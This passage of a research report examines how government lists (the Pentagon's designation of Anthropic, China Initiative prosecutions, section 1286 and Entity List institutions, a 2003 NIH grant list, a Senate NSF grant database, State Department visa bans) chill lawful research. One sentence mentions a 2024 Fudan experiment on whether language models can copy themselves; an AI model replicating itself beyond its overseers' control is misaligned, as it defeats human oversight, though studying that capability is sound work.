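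OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence of deterrence. It came so soon after Hegseth's post that OpenAI must have started negotiating before then, although OpenAI may already have known about his threats against Anthropic. The January order to put "any lawful use" into every contract also pressured all suppliers, with or without a designation. Amodei's memorandum is unreliable evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to, because he was describing a competitor at the height of a dispute.

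A fair test would compare each laboratory's published usage policy and government contract terms across three periods: before January 2026, between the January order and the designation, and after the designation. Changes in the middle period would suggest that the Pentagon's purchasing rule was the cause, while changes in March or after the September ruling would fit deterrence better. The contract terms matter most and are the hardest to obtain. Lin named no laboratory in her order that had changed its limits out of fear, but she had no legal reason to look for one.

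### Researchers who spoke and researchers who did not

There is good evidence that the designation did not silence the field. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The employees who supported Anthropic in court had already stated their views publicly in March, when the threat was new. Government lawyers noted that Anthropic "continues to speak freely".

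The letter's 1,100 signatures do not rule out that the designation silenced some people, because the number who would have signed without it is unknown. If 1,500 would have signed, the designation deterred 400 of them. If only 900 would have, it angered another 200 into signing.

The people who sign are also likely to be those with the least to fear, such as senior researchers who could easily find another job. The letter came out while Lin's injunction was blocking most of the measures. Signing with a thousand colleagues is much safer than publishing a paper alone about how one's employer's model might fail in a weapon. If people follow the norm around them, as Penney theorizes, a large letter can make one kind of speech feel normal while people still avoid another.

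The designation also threatens employers rather than individual researchers. A company that wants Pentagon work might ask its staff to drop a critical paper or keep its policy team quiet, and outsiders would not know. Comparing the share of staff who signed at companies with and without large defence contracts would help a little, though the two kinds of company may attract different people. An anonymous survey could ask safety researchers whether they or their managers had dropped a publication, talk or public comment about military AI since February 2026, and why. Some respondents would blame the designation for decisions they would have made anyway, so the survey should also ask about work unrelated to the military.

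### How the case differs from foreign listings

Zhipu and BAAI could ask a government committee in writing to remove them from the Entity List, while Anthropic could go to court as an American company with rights to free speech and due process. It obtained a preliminary injunction 17 days after suing. Lin observed that section 3252 will often operate lawfully without advance notice, because many of its targets are foreign actors without due process rights. However, the D.C. Circuit extended some procedural protection to a listed Chinese company in August 2026.

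Anthropic could also afford two lawsuits at once and had several billion dollars of revenue to justify the cost. It attracted allies that a Chinese laboratory could hardly expect, including the libertarian Cato Institute. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta also supported the company. A small American company that makes safety-testing tools and earns most of its income from one Pentagon contract has the same constitutional rights, but it might go bankrupt before a judge ruled. It would therefore have a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and say nothing.

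The two kinds of listing also discourage different things. Zhipu's listing may lead American researchers to avoid it as a partner. Researchers at other American laboratories can still work with Anthropic's researchers and cite their papers, but Anthropic's designation may make them reluctant to publicly criticise how the government uses AI. Counts of joint papers would not measure that reluctance.

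## Measured changes in collaboration under the China Initiative and research security lists

The China Initiative was a prosecution programme that the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage. It led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. It was not a designation list, but researchers have measured what happened to lawful research while it ran, using much larger samples and better comparison groups than any study of a list. None of these studies is about AI safety, and only some include computer scientists.

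In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, as part of a second campaign that overlapped with the China Initiative. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the publicly known investigations involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and that about 90% of the investigations concerned links with China. Some of those scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

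Few of the Justice Department's China Initiative cases included a charge of economic espionage. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) notes that many instead involved researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese posts or income while receiving federal money. Working with a Chinese partner remained lawful, but mistakes on disclosure forms now carried a much greater legal risk.

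### What scientists said they feared

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. According to a brief from Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% avoided applying for federal grants. Engineering and computer science faculty were among the groups more likely to report fear. The 2022 preprint acknowledges that this was a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to answer, so the percentages could be too high.

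The same study used the affiliations on scientists' papers to track their moves. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. But departures were already rising before then, and Chinese universities were becoming more attractive employers, so the Initiative probably caused only part of the increase.

A 2021 survey by Lee and Li compared ethnically Chinese scientists with other scientists. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports its finding that 50.7% of ethnically Chinese scientists had considerable fear of US government surveillance, against 11.7% of other scientists. Of the scientists in the survey who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly, according to Aghion and colleagues. The most common reason, given by 61.2% of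 those who had done so, was a wish to keep their distance from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. This group made up roughly one in ten of the scientists with recent research involving China.

### Papers and citations in the life sciences

Jia and colleagues compared how the output of two groups of senior life scientists at US institutions changed after 2018, using a method called difference-in-differences. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had each written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 scientists who had written with co-authors in other foreign countries but not in China.

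The scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer papers in PubMed, the main medical database, than the comparison group's trend would predict. They had been averaging 5.9 a year, so the loss was roughly one paper per scientist every eight years. Their citations fell much more, by about 10%. Jia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the papers had become worse or other scientists less willing to cite them.

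Several checks support the result. The two groups had not been diverging before 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. The losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or had more joint work with China. Collaboration with other countries did not make up for the missing Chinese papers.

The investigated scientists alone could not have produced this decline, because even if all 214 were in the sample, they would make up only 0.6% of the first group. Losses were no greater at universities with publicly reported investigations than at others. Fear spreading between campuses through the news could explain this, but so could general tension between the United States and China.

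Interviews with 12 scientists help explain what happened. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some said that they could technically combine such projects with federal funding, but that any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny and that they had to keep consulting their universities about changing rules. This resembles Schauer's account of a chilling effect, but 12 interviews, mostly with senior scientists, are not enough to show how common it was.

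### Lost grants and changes of topic

Scientists may keep publishing but give up a subject, a change that paper counts miss. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, looked for such changes across science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors worked elsewhere. To detect a change of topic, they compared the mix of journals cited in each new paper with the mix cited in the scientist's papers from an earlier five-year period.

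After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group and moved further from their old research topics. The preprint gives the example of Gang Chen, an MIT professor who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics after the government's failed prosecution of him. The funding gap could be because these scientists applied for fewer grants or because reviewers rejected more of their applications, and only the first would be a chilling effect.

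Scientists who kept their old research topics had a significant loss of federal funding relative to their counterparts, while those who changed topic the most did not. Changing topic may not explain this difference, since scientists with secure jobs and large laboratories may find it easier both to change topic and to win grants. In the fields that Li and colleagues classed as high-risk, such as nanotechnology and electronics, changing topic was associated with larger funding losses.

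By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The departures were concentrated in two broad areas, one of which was engineering and computing. This is the result in these studies most relevant to AI, but the category includes civil engineers and many others as well as machine-learning researchers.

### Chinese researchers who relied on American co-authors

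Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on US co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. They use "China Initiative" to mean all the restrictions the Trump administration introduced in 2018, including the NIH investigations, so their results cannot be attributed to the prosecutions alone.

The researchers who had relied on Americans published about 1% fewer papers afterwards, though the difference was only weakly significant. Their citations fell by 6% and their papers in the most cited journals by about 9%. They found as many new co-authors as before, but in other countries, and these co-authors had weaker citation records on average.

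Old partnerships lasted better than new ones. The probability of publishing with a new or recent American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, while the probability of publishing with a long-standing one rose by 1.5 points. Young researchers who hadn't yet met their future co-authors therefore probably lost more than professors with long-standing partners.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. They extrapolated this figure roughly from the individual results and mention a similar study by Li and Wang that found considerably smaller effects. Losses were largest in physics and chemistry, and greater in fields that Americans dominated. The 16 fields included computer science, but the focus on leading journals suits that field poorly because AI researchers publish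 much of their best work at conferences.

### Why fear and publication counts differ

| Study | People studied | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the US | None | 61% had considered leaving; 45% avoided federal grants |
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with co-authors in China | 78,086 with co-authors in other countries | 2% fewer PubMed papers; about 10% fewer citations |
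| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 with co-authors in other countries | 17.5% less federal funding; larger changes of topic |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China reliant on US co-authors | 17,858 reliant on European co-authors | 6% fewer citations; 9% fewer top-journal papers |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese scientists in the US | Matched scientists of other ethnicities | 2–6% fewer papers |

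Half of the ethnically Chinese scientists in one survey reported considerable fear, yet the studies of publications found only a few per cent fewer papers. Both results may well be right, although the surveys could have exaggerated the fear. Frightened scientists still have students to supervise and careers to protect, so they may keep publishing but change their topics or collaborators. The changes in funding, topics and partners fit this explanation, and all were larger or clearer than the change in the number of papers.

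Jia and colleagues think their figures may understate the long-term effect, because a project that nobody started in 2019 might have produced its first paper in 2022, after the data in two of the studies end.

The studies also covered different groups. Xie and colleagues surveyed only scientists of Chinese descent, while Jia and colleagues followed everyone with a co-author in China, and surnames suggest that fewer than 30% of that group were of Asian heritage. The difference between the studies' percentages therefore doesn't measure exaggeration.

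### The Pentagon's list of foreign research institutions

Congress created the Pentagon's list of foreign research institutions in section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. On 23 July 2026, the Pentagon published an update that lists 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Eighty-eight of them are in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

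The early 1286 list mostly covered defence universities and military academies. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) shows that a June 2025 update added civilian institutions such as Chongqing University and the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. The 2026 update added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's most prestigious universities. Frontado's *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (2026) describes this as extending the restrictions beyond military-linked institutions, though the Pentagon would say that both universities have such links.

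For several years, a match with a listed institution served mainly as a warning. Since fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, says the ban covers grants and contracts, rules out equipment from listed institutions, and applies to all employees of the funded university.

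The section 1286 funding ban applies to fundamental research, which export controls mostly don't cover. Suppose an American professor wants a Pentagon grant to study how easily attackers can mislead image-recognition models, and her co-author works at Shanghai Jiao Tong. Even if their paper needed no export licence, the Pentagon could not fund the project while her co-author took part, so she would have to find another partner or funder.

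Changing funder might not remove all the risk. According to Kharon, the Pentagon has warned that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution "may negatively impact" eligibility for federal funding. The professor could therefore worry that an unfunded paper from this year will count against her next application. ExecutiveGov reports that the department also urged strict caution before sharing data with listed institutions.

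Universities have passed on this advice in broad terms. The University of Illinois told its researchers to exercise "extreme caution" before starting, continuing or expanding even informal collaborations. This may lead to over-compliance, but it has a basis in the Pentagon's own warning, which goes further than its funding ban. Savage Minds' partisan article *US Targets Chinese Universities* wrongly claims that no US institution can now do joint research with those on the list.

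Checking whether a co-author's institute is listed can also take some care. The University of Pittsburgh's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* gives aliases and subordinate institutes under the main entries, so a search for an institute's usual English name could miss it, and a search for "Chinese Academy of Sciences" could find a listed institute unrelated to the co-author's.

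### Canada's list and Australia's university tracker

Canada's rule is narrower. In January 2024 its government published a list of about 100 Named Research Organizations in China, Russia and Iran, together with a list of sensitive technologies that includes machine learning. A project is ineligible for a federal grant only if it aims to advance one of those technologies and someone working on it currently holds a post at a listed organisation or receives money or other support from one. The researchers must sign a statement that they have no such ties. A Canadian who once co-wrote a paper with someone at a listed university can still apply, which removes much of the uncertainty that the Pentagon's warning creates.

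The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, has run its China Defence Universities Tracker since 2019. The tracker describes Chinese institutions' military and security links and rates the risk of working with them. It is only loosely a designation list, because ASPI has no power to penalise anyone and a listing has no automatic legal effect. A university that treats a high rating as a ban is making its own rule. The tracker also distinguishes degrees of risk, unlike the American list, which an institution is either on or off.

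Nobody appears to have measured how either the Canadian list or the tracker has affected joint papers. The Canadian list's effect would be easier to study because Canada's technology list allows a comparison. If joint papers on machine learning fell while joint papers with the same universities on unlisted subjects did not, the policy would be a likely cause.

### Joint papers with universities on the Entity List

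There is one study of what happened to universities on a US list. *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) used more than 360,000 papers to examine the "Seven Sons of National Defence", Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry, including Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang. Their joint papers with Americans grew steadily from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while their work with other Chinese institutions and with other countries continued to grow.

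The listing dates fit poorly with Lu and Xiao's claim that the Entity List caused the fall. BIS listed the two Harbin universities in 2020, after the growth had stopped, not in May 2019 as Lu and Xiao write. It had listed Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the seven, in 2001, so American collaboration with those two grew for years while they were on the list.

The study has no comparison group of unlisted Chinese universities, and Lu and Xiao say they have not yet measured causal effects. They also mention that the US government denied visas to growing numbers of students and staff from the listed universities, which could reduce joint work even without a listing. The continued growth in joint work with other countries is evidence that the universities had not withdrawn from international research in general, but it is equally consistent with an effect of the Entity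 List, the China Initiative or visa policy.

### Separating a list's effect from general tension

US–China collaboration fell too widely for one list to explain it. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that joint technical research peaked in 2019. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) also dates the fall to 2019, before the pandemic, and finds that it was sharper than any fall in collaboration between China and the European Union. Some of the change was not specific to China. The share of NIH-funded papers with a foreign co-author from any country fell from 34.1% in 2018 to 31.9% in 2023, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*.

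Flynn and colleagues provide the best evidence that tension alone can deter people. They found that from around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. The change extended to students who were not from China. No policy of the period banned such students, which suggests that hostile public sentiment deterred them. Researchers who compare outcomes before and after the Initiative, or any list from these years, could mistake this longer decline for its effect.

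Jia and Aghion used designs that account for the pandemic and other worldwide changes, because the comparison groups went through them too. These designs do not separate the effects of one American policy from those of another. To do that, researchers need to compare people or projects affected by a particular list with others that face the same political tension but are not affected by the list.

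The section 1286 list's ban covers only Pentagon money, so researchers can now compare Pentagon-funded joint papers with other joint papers. They could count both kinds written with Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong before and after July 2026, and do the same for similar Chinese universities that are still unlisted.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Americans wrote 100 Pentagon-funded papers and 1,000 other papers with the listed universities in the year before the update, then 20 and 850 in a later year. Over the same period, joint papers with the unlisted universities that had no Pentagon funding fell from 1,000 to 950. General tension would then explain about 50 of the 150 missing papers without Pentagon funding. The listing apparently deterred the other 100, although the ban did not apply to them. In this example, the list stops more work outside the ban (100 papers) than inside it (80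 papers).

The method has weaknesses. Authors do not always report their funding accurately, and a team that gave up its Pentagon grant to keep a Chinese partner would move from one count to the other. Officials may also have listed Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong because the universities' ties to American laboratories were already causing concern. Gathering the data will also take time, since work on many papers that appear in late 2026 began long before the update.

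### When less collaboration was the aim

Some people behind these policies would regard fewer joint papers as a success. ASPI says the fall since 2019 is a sign that policies against the exploitation of research "are having an effect". In August 2026, as the Pentagon began auditing universities' research security, Emil Michael, who is in charge of its research, said the Pentagon had "zero tolerance for academic partnerships that compromise our national security", according to ClearanceJobs. Michael is also the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic.

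The case for listing is strongest for the defence universities. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, found that technology companies had trained staff of the Seven Sons in semiconductor manufacturing in 2018 and 2019, and it called adding such universities to the Entity List "overdue, if imperfect". There is also evidence against the civilian universities. Kharon reports that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong worked on hypersonic weapons while it and the university maintained research ties with American universities and companies. An American materials scientist might reasonably want to know that, and might stop working with the laboratory even if the government did not require it.

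The measured losses extend far beyond such laboratories. Jia and colleagues found them across most institutions and in fields with no connection to national security. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had had "unintended consequences" and created a difficult climate for Asian researchers. The government cannot count the losses it regrets as a success, though it can still want other collaborations to end. To judge the policy, researchers would therefore have to sort the lost projects by partner and subject, and none of the studies does this.

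Officials may also widen the group they want to deter. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the government tends to use a new power first against targets it can easily justify and then broaden its use. The section 1286 list has followed that pattern, so a professor who chose a civilian university as a safe partner in 2024 could have found it on the list two years later.

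### How far the results apply to AI safety

The effects on AI safety research are probably in the same direction, but they may differ in size. Life scientists depend heavily on the NIH, and some whom Jia and colleagues interviewed had lost access to laboratories and machines in China. Safety researchers can often download the model they want to study, and many work for companies or are funded by private grants. The Pentagon's ban affects them only if they take Pentagon money. A similar rule at the National Science Foundation would matter more, because the foundation funds much academic computer science. Savage Minds reports that the foundation announced such a plan in July 2026, but this needs a better source.

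Other features of AI safety research could make the losses larger. Aghion and colleagues found the greatest harm in subjects that Americans dominated, because Chinese researchers had few equally good partners elsewhere. American and British groups are prominent in AI safety. The field is also young and most of its partnerships are new, so it has more to lose if new partnerships are the first to suffer. Some of the universities on the list do relevant work. Computer scientists at Fudan, for example, published a much-discussed experiment in 2024 on whether language models can copy themselves.

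Any effect on joint safety papers would be hard to detect because there are so few of them. Suppose American and Chinese researchers write 40 in a normal year. Chance alone would typically move that total by about six in either direction, so nobody could reliably detect a 10% fall, or four papers. Jia and colleagues could detect a 2% change only because they followed more than 100,000 scientists. Losing four papers could still matter a great deal if one of them would have revealed a serious flaw in a widely used model.

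Safety researchers often post preprints that they never publish in a journal, so these papers would be missing from PubMed and from counts of papers in leading journals. Citation counts are also less reliable when citations are split between a preprint and a later conference version. But preprints appear within weeks of being finished, so a study using them could detect a change sooner. The study would need to record each author's affiliation from the paper itself and track changes in topics and collaborators as well as the number of papers.

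## Lists that name grants and individual researchers

A scientist whose university is on the Pentagon's list can move to another one, but a list that names the scientist or their grant still applies after a move. In 2003 the NIH received a list of medical research grants from Congress. In 2025 a Senate committee published a database of grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the State Department barred five people from entering the United States over their work on harmful online content. None of these lists was meant to target AI safety, though the two from 2025 involve related research.

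### The list that reached the NIH by mistake

In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied a political dispute in which nobody lost a grant. In July 2003, the Republican congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. In October, Republican members asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of those five grants and five others. The next day, a committee staffer who was meant to send him details of the ten grants mistakenly sent a list of more than 250, held by 157 scientists, most of whom studied sexual behaviour, drug use and other subjects related to HIV.

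The Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the list. Some weeks later the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, said it had written the list. Zerhouni had every grant reviewed anyway, and the reviewers found all the studies scientifically sound.

Kempner, a sociologist, interviewed 30 of the scientists in 2005 and 2006. She then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants had come up in the amendment, the hearing or the list, and 82 (51%) replied. She counted a change as self-censorship only if the scientist blamed the controversy for it.

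| Reported response | Share of the 82 who replied |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH applications | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Changed career or country | 4 people |

The words the scientists removed included "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most considered these changes cosmetic, and NIH project officers often recommended them. But some of the officers' suggestions went further, and one scientist admitted that following them could mean doing a different project. Another stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and studied married heterosexual couples instead.

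Of the four who made larger changes, two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

The scientists' beliefs about their own prospects help explain these choices. More than half thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only about a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner found that many felt safe because they had censored themselves. All but eight had applied to the NIH again. About 10% felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Those who said the attack had strengthened their commitment also censored themselves.

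### How much the survey can establish

Nearly half of the scientists did not reply, so the true shares could be quite different. About 42 people said they had removed words. The share of the whole group that did so would be 26% if none of the 80 nonrespondents had, and 75% if all of them had. For dropped studies, the lowest possible share is about 9%. These limits assume that people answered accurately two to three years after the events.

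Nonresponse could have biased the results in either direction. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were keen to speak out. Kempner surveyed only people who already held NIH grants, so her study would not include a doctoral student who saw the list and chose another subject. Losing such students might do more harm.

The survey shows that some scientists believed the controversy had changed their work, and it describes the changes. Without a comparison group, it can't show how many would have made the same changes anyway. The Bush administration was restricting other work on HIV and sexual health at the time, for instance by limiting how many government scientists could attend international AIDS conferences. Kempner accepts that she did not demonstrate that the controversy caused the changes. The survey of scientists of Chinese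 descent under the China Initiative has the same weakness.

Most of the scientists assumed that the coalition had searched the NIH's public database for certain keywords. If so, the search would have missed researchers who studied similar subjects but described them in other words, and those researchers might have served as a comparison group. Asking both groups the same questions could have isolated the effect of appearing on the list, though the unlisted researchers may also have been frightened. It is too late to measure this effect from the NIH's records, because the scientists removed the words that a search would look for.

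### The Senate database of NSF grants

In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz and other Senate Republicans published a report claiming that NSF had spent more than $2.05 billion on questionable projects under President Biden. According to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Defending Hidden Figures*, Cruz counted 3,483 grants, more than a tenth of those NSF had awarded in the period. He did not release the full database until February 2025, so outsiders could not check the total for four months.

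The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF* describes the funded projects as promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or advancing "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda". Cruz, who chairs the committee, said DEI had eroded confidence in the scientific community. He asked NSF to give the grants "significant scrutiny", according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Sen. Cruz-Led Investigation Labels $18M in Cornell Research Grants as Promoting DEI* (2025).

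Congress is entitled to ask how NSF spends public money, and NSF already publishes its grants. The committee added a political label to each grant it listed, and some of the labels look plainly wrong. Undark (2025) describes a listed project that was meant to help throat cancer patients recover faster from radiation therapy. Michigan Public (2025) reports that another grant helped schoolchildren broadcast a solar eclipse to children elsewhere in the country.

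These mistakes suggest that the staff searched for keywords and did not read each project closely. The Democrats' rebuttal includes an appendix on DEI terminology, which fits this explanation. NSF asks applicants to describe a project's wider benefits to society, and many write about encouraging under-represented students. One such sentence could put a cancer project on the list.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* reports a check of a random sample of the database's grants. If the rate of about 40% held for the whole database, about 1,400 grants would fit the committee's label and 2,100 would not. Another reader could reach a different figure, because the label covers both promoting diversity and spreading class warfare propaganda. A grant that pays for outreach to minority students arguably does the first, but hardly anyone would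 say it does the second.

There is no known count of the AI fairness, ethics or safety grants in the database. Michigan Public's headline mentions self-driving cars, so at least some of the listed work was related to AI. Fairness research was probably easier to catch with a word search than other AI research, because it is hard to describe a test for racial bias in a hiring program without mentioning race or bias. A project on making image-recognition systems harder to fool would not need those words. Anyone could check this by sorting NSF's AI grants by subject and comparing the share of each subject's grants that appears in the database with the overall share of about 10%.

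Undark reported on 21 February 2025, ten days after the release, that NSF did not seem to have acted on the list, but that researchers were confused and worried. The Harvard Crimson reported that NSF and the NIH had frozen grant reviews during an audit, after President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI programmes, and that the list gave the administration a set of possible cuts.

In April 2025, NSF began cancelling grants on subjects including diversity and misinformation. It may have used the database to choose them, but Trump's order alone was enough reason to look for the same projects. Finding out would require comparing listed and unlisted grants on similar subjects.

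Researchers do not yet have a good measure of how the database changed the wording of new proposals. If AI researchers responded as Kempner's scientists did, they might describe a study of racial bias in hiring software as a study of "reliability". The experiment could be identical, but other researchers would have more trouble finding it, and a later count of fairness grants would be lower partly because the vocabulary had changed.

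### Visa bans for work on online harms

The State Department's list was much shorter, but it carried a penalty from the start. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes how the policy grew in his opinion in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. An internal memorandum listed examples of censorship, including threatening to arrest people for what they do on American platforms and fining platforms that refuse to remove content. The department first used the policy in July, against Brazilian judges.

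In December the department went much further with a cable, reported by NPR, that told consular officers to review the careers of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to look for grounds to refuse anyone who had worked on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety (protecting users from abuse). The government has acknowledged the cable but has never released it. Its categories could plausibly cover someone who tests whether an AI company's chatbot spreads false claims.

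On 23 December Rubio announced action against five people, whom he accused of leading efforts to make American platforms suppress views they opposed:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, had warned Elon Musk in 2024 that his platform X could face penalties under European law.
- Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which documents hate and disinformation and urges platforms and advertisers to act on it.
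- Clare Melford leads the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation.
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg work at HateAid, a German non-profit that helps victims of online abuse to have it removed.

Rubio barred all five from the country and said the department was ready to expand the list. He relied on a law that lets him exclude foreigners whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy. The law normally protects lawful speech, but he can override that protection by personally deciding that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. He must then inform four committees of Congress. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, received no warning before Rubio declared him deportable. On 25 December, he obtained a court order against his detention.

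Weeks later, the department wrote in its strategic plan that it would also use financial sanctions against "censorship". Sanctions would threaten joint research much more, because if the Treasury put a disinformation researcher on the SDN list, American co-authors would face the same legal doubts as they do with a listed institute.

### What the technology researchers told the court

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued on 9 March 2026. It has about 500 members in 47 countries, including Ahmed's and Melford's organisations. The coalition argued in its complaint that the policy's scope could not be determined because the government had not publicly identified which work it covered (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2026).

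According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the coalition supported its request for an injunction with declarations from its executive director, Brandi Geurkink, and from Melford, Daniel Rogers, Emma Briant, J. Nathan Matias, Rebekah Tromble and an anonymous "Member A". Carrie DeCell, one of the coalition's lawyers, submitted another declaration with exhibits. The government filed a declaration by Larry Talbott. The institute and Protect Democracy represent the coalition.

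Boasberg relied mainly on three of these declarations for evidence of changed behaviour. Geurkink said that foreign members had refused to put their names to the coalition's report on the state of the field. Some had asked it to remove their names from its website, and many no longer signed in at events. The coalition stopped holding events in the United States. It also split its annual summit in two, with one part abroad and one in the United States, so that nobody would have to cross a border, which will cost it tens of thousands of dollars.

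Member A had stopped travelling abroad and now worked with the coalition only out of public view. Briant, a British visiting professor at Notre Dame, said she censored her own writing and speaking, and considered the risk of detention when deciding whether to accept invitations, even within the United States.

These specific, sworn accounts are better evidence than a general complaint about fear. But only two of the three witnesses described changes in their own research careers, and Geurkink spoke for an organisation that wanted to win its case. The declarations can't show how many of the 500 members changed their work. Boasberg did not need to know, because it was enough that the policy had impaired the coalition's own activities.

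Some foreign members who live in the United States skipped the coalition's 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared that officials would not let them back in. The summit almost certainly took place before Rubio named the five people on December 23, so those absences are evidence about the earlier policy, or about immigration enforcement in general, but not about the list of names. The refusals to sign in at events came after December and are more likely to be a response to the list.

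### The ruling and the state of the case

The government argued that it was acting against foreign censorship and that the coalition's members had chosen to stay away. Its lawyer told Boasberg that a person with no ties to a foreign government who merely advocated content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy". This assurance would have been a useful safe harbour if the department had put it in writing and followed it. When Boasberg asked how the assurance fitted the five names, the lawyer said he did not have the full records on those decisions.

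Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it penalised people who favoured more content moderation but not those who favoured less. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech, and thought Breton was a closer case than the other four.

The ruling helps people who feared they would be next more than it helps the five. Boasberg did not review any individual decision, so he did not restore anyone's right to enter. He also refused to bar the government from using information in the case for immigration enforcement, though he said the coalition could ask again if a more concrete threat appeared. A member who testified under her own name therefore has no special protection from retaliation.

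The Knight First Amendment Institute lists the lawsuit as ongoing. In May the government asked the court to dismiss it for lack of injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). After the July ruling the coalition asked Boasberg to clarify his order. He partly granted the request and ordered further arguments, which both sides have since filed.

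### Notice and reply

| | NIH list, 2003 | NSF database, 2024–2025 | Visa bans, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Traditional Values Coalition, by its own account | Senate Republicans | State Department |
| Named | More than 250 grants and 157 scientists | 3,483 grants | Five people |
| Method | Probably a keyword search | Probably a keyword search | A decision about each person |
| Warning | None reported | None reported | None for Ahmed |
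| Reply | NIH reviewed and defended every grant | Public statements; no formal procedure reported | Lawsuits |
| Penalty | None | None in the first ten days; later effect unclear | Bar on entry; deportation threat for Ahmed |

The NIH scientists had the best protection, because the agency that paid them also defended them. The woman who ran the eclipse broadcast learned she was on a list only when the database was released. She could object in public, but the committee had no obvious reason to consider her objection. H.R. 8283 would leave people on the attackers list in much the same position as her, with no built-in way to reply.

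Withdrawing a list may do little good once people have seen it. The Republicans disowned the NIH list at once, and the agency cleared every grant on it within about three months, but scientists were still changing their applications because of the list more than two years later. A right of reply before publication would probably have protected them better than an apology afterwards.

### Being named and losing money

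Kempner's study is the best evidence that naming can change research even when nobody loses funding. But money still mattered to the scientists, who changed their applications to win the next grant. A list of people who did not depend on the NIH might have had a much smaller effect. Private donors pay for some AI safety research, and the researchers they support may care less about a senator's opinion than university researchers who need NSF grants do.

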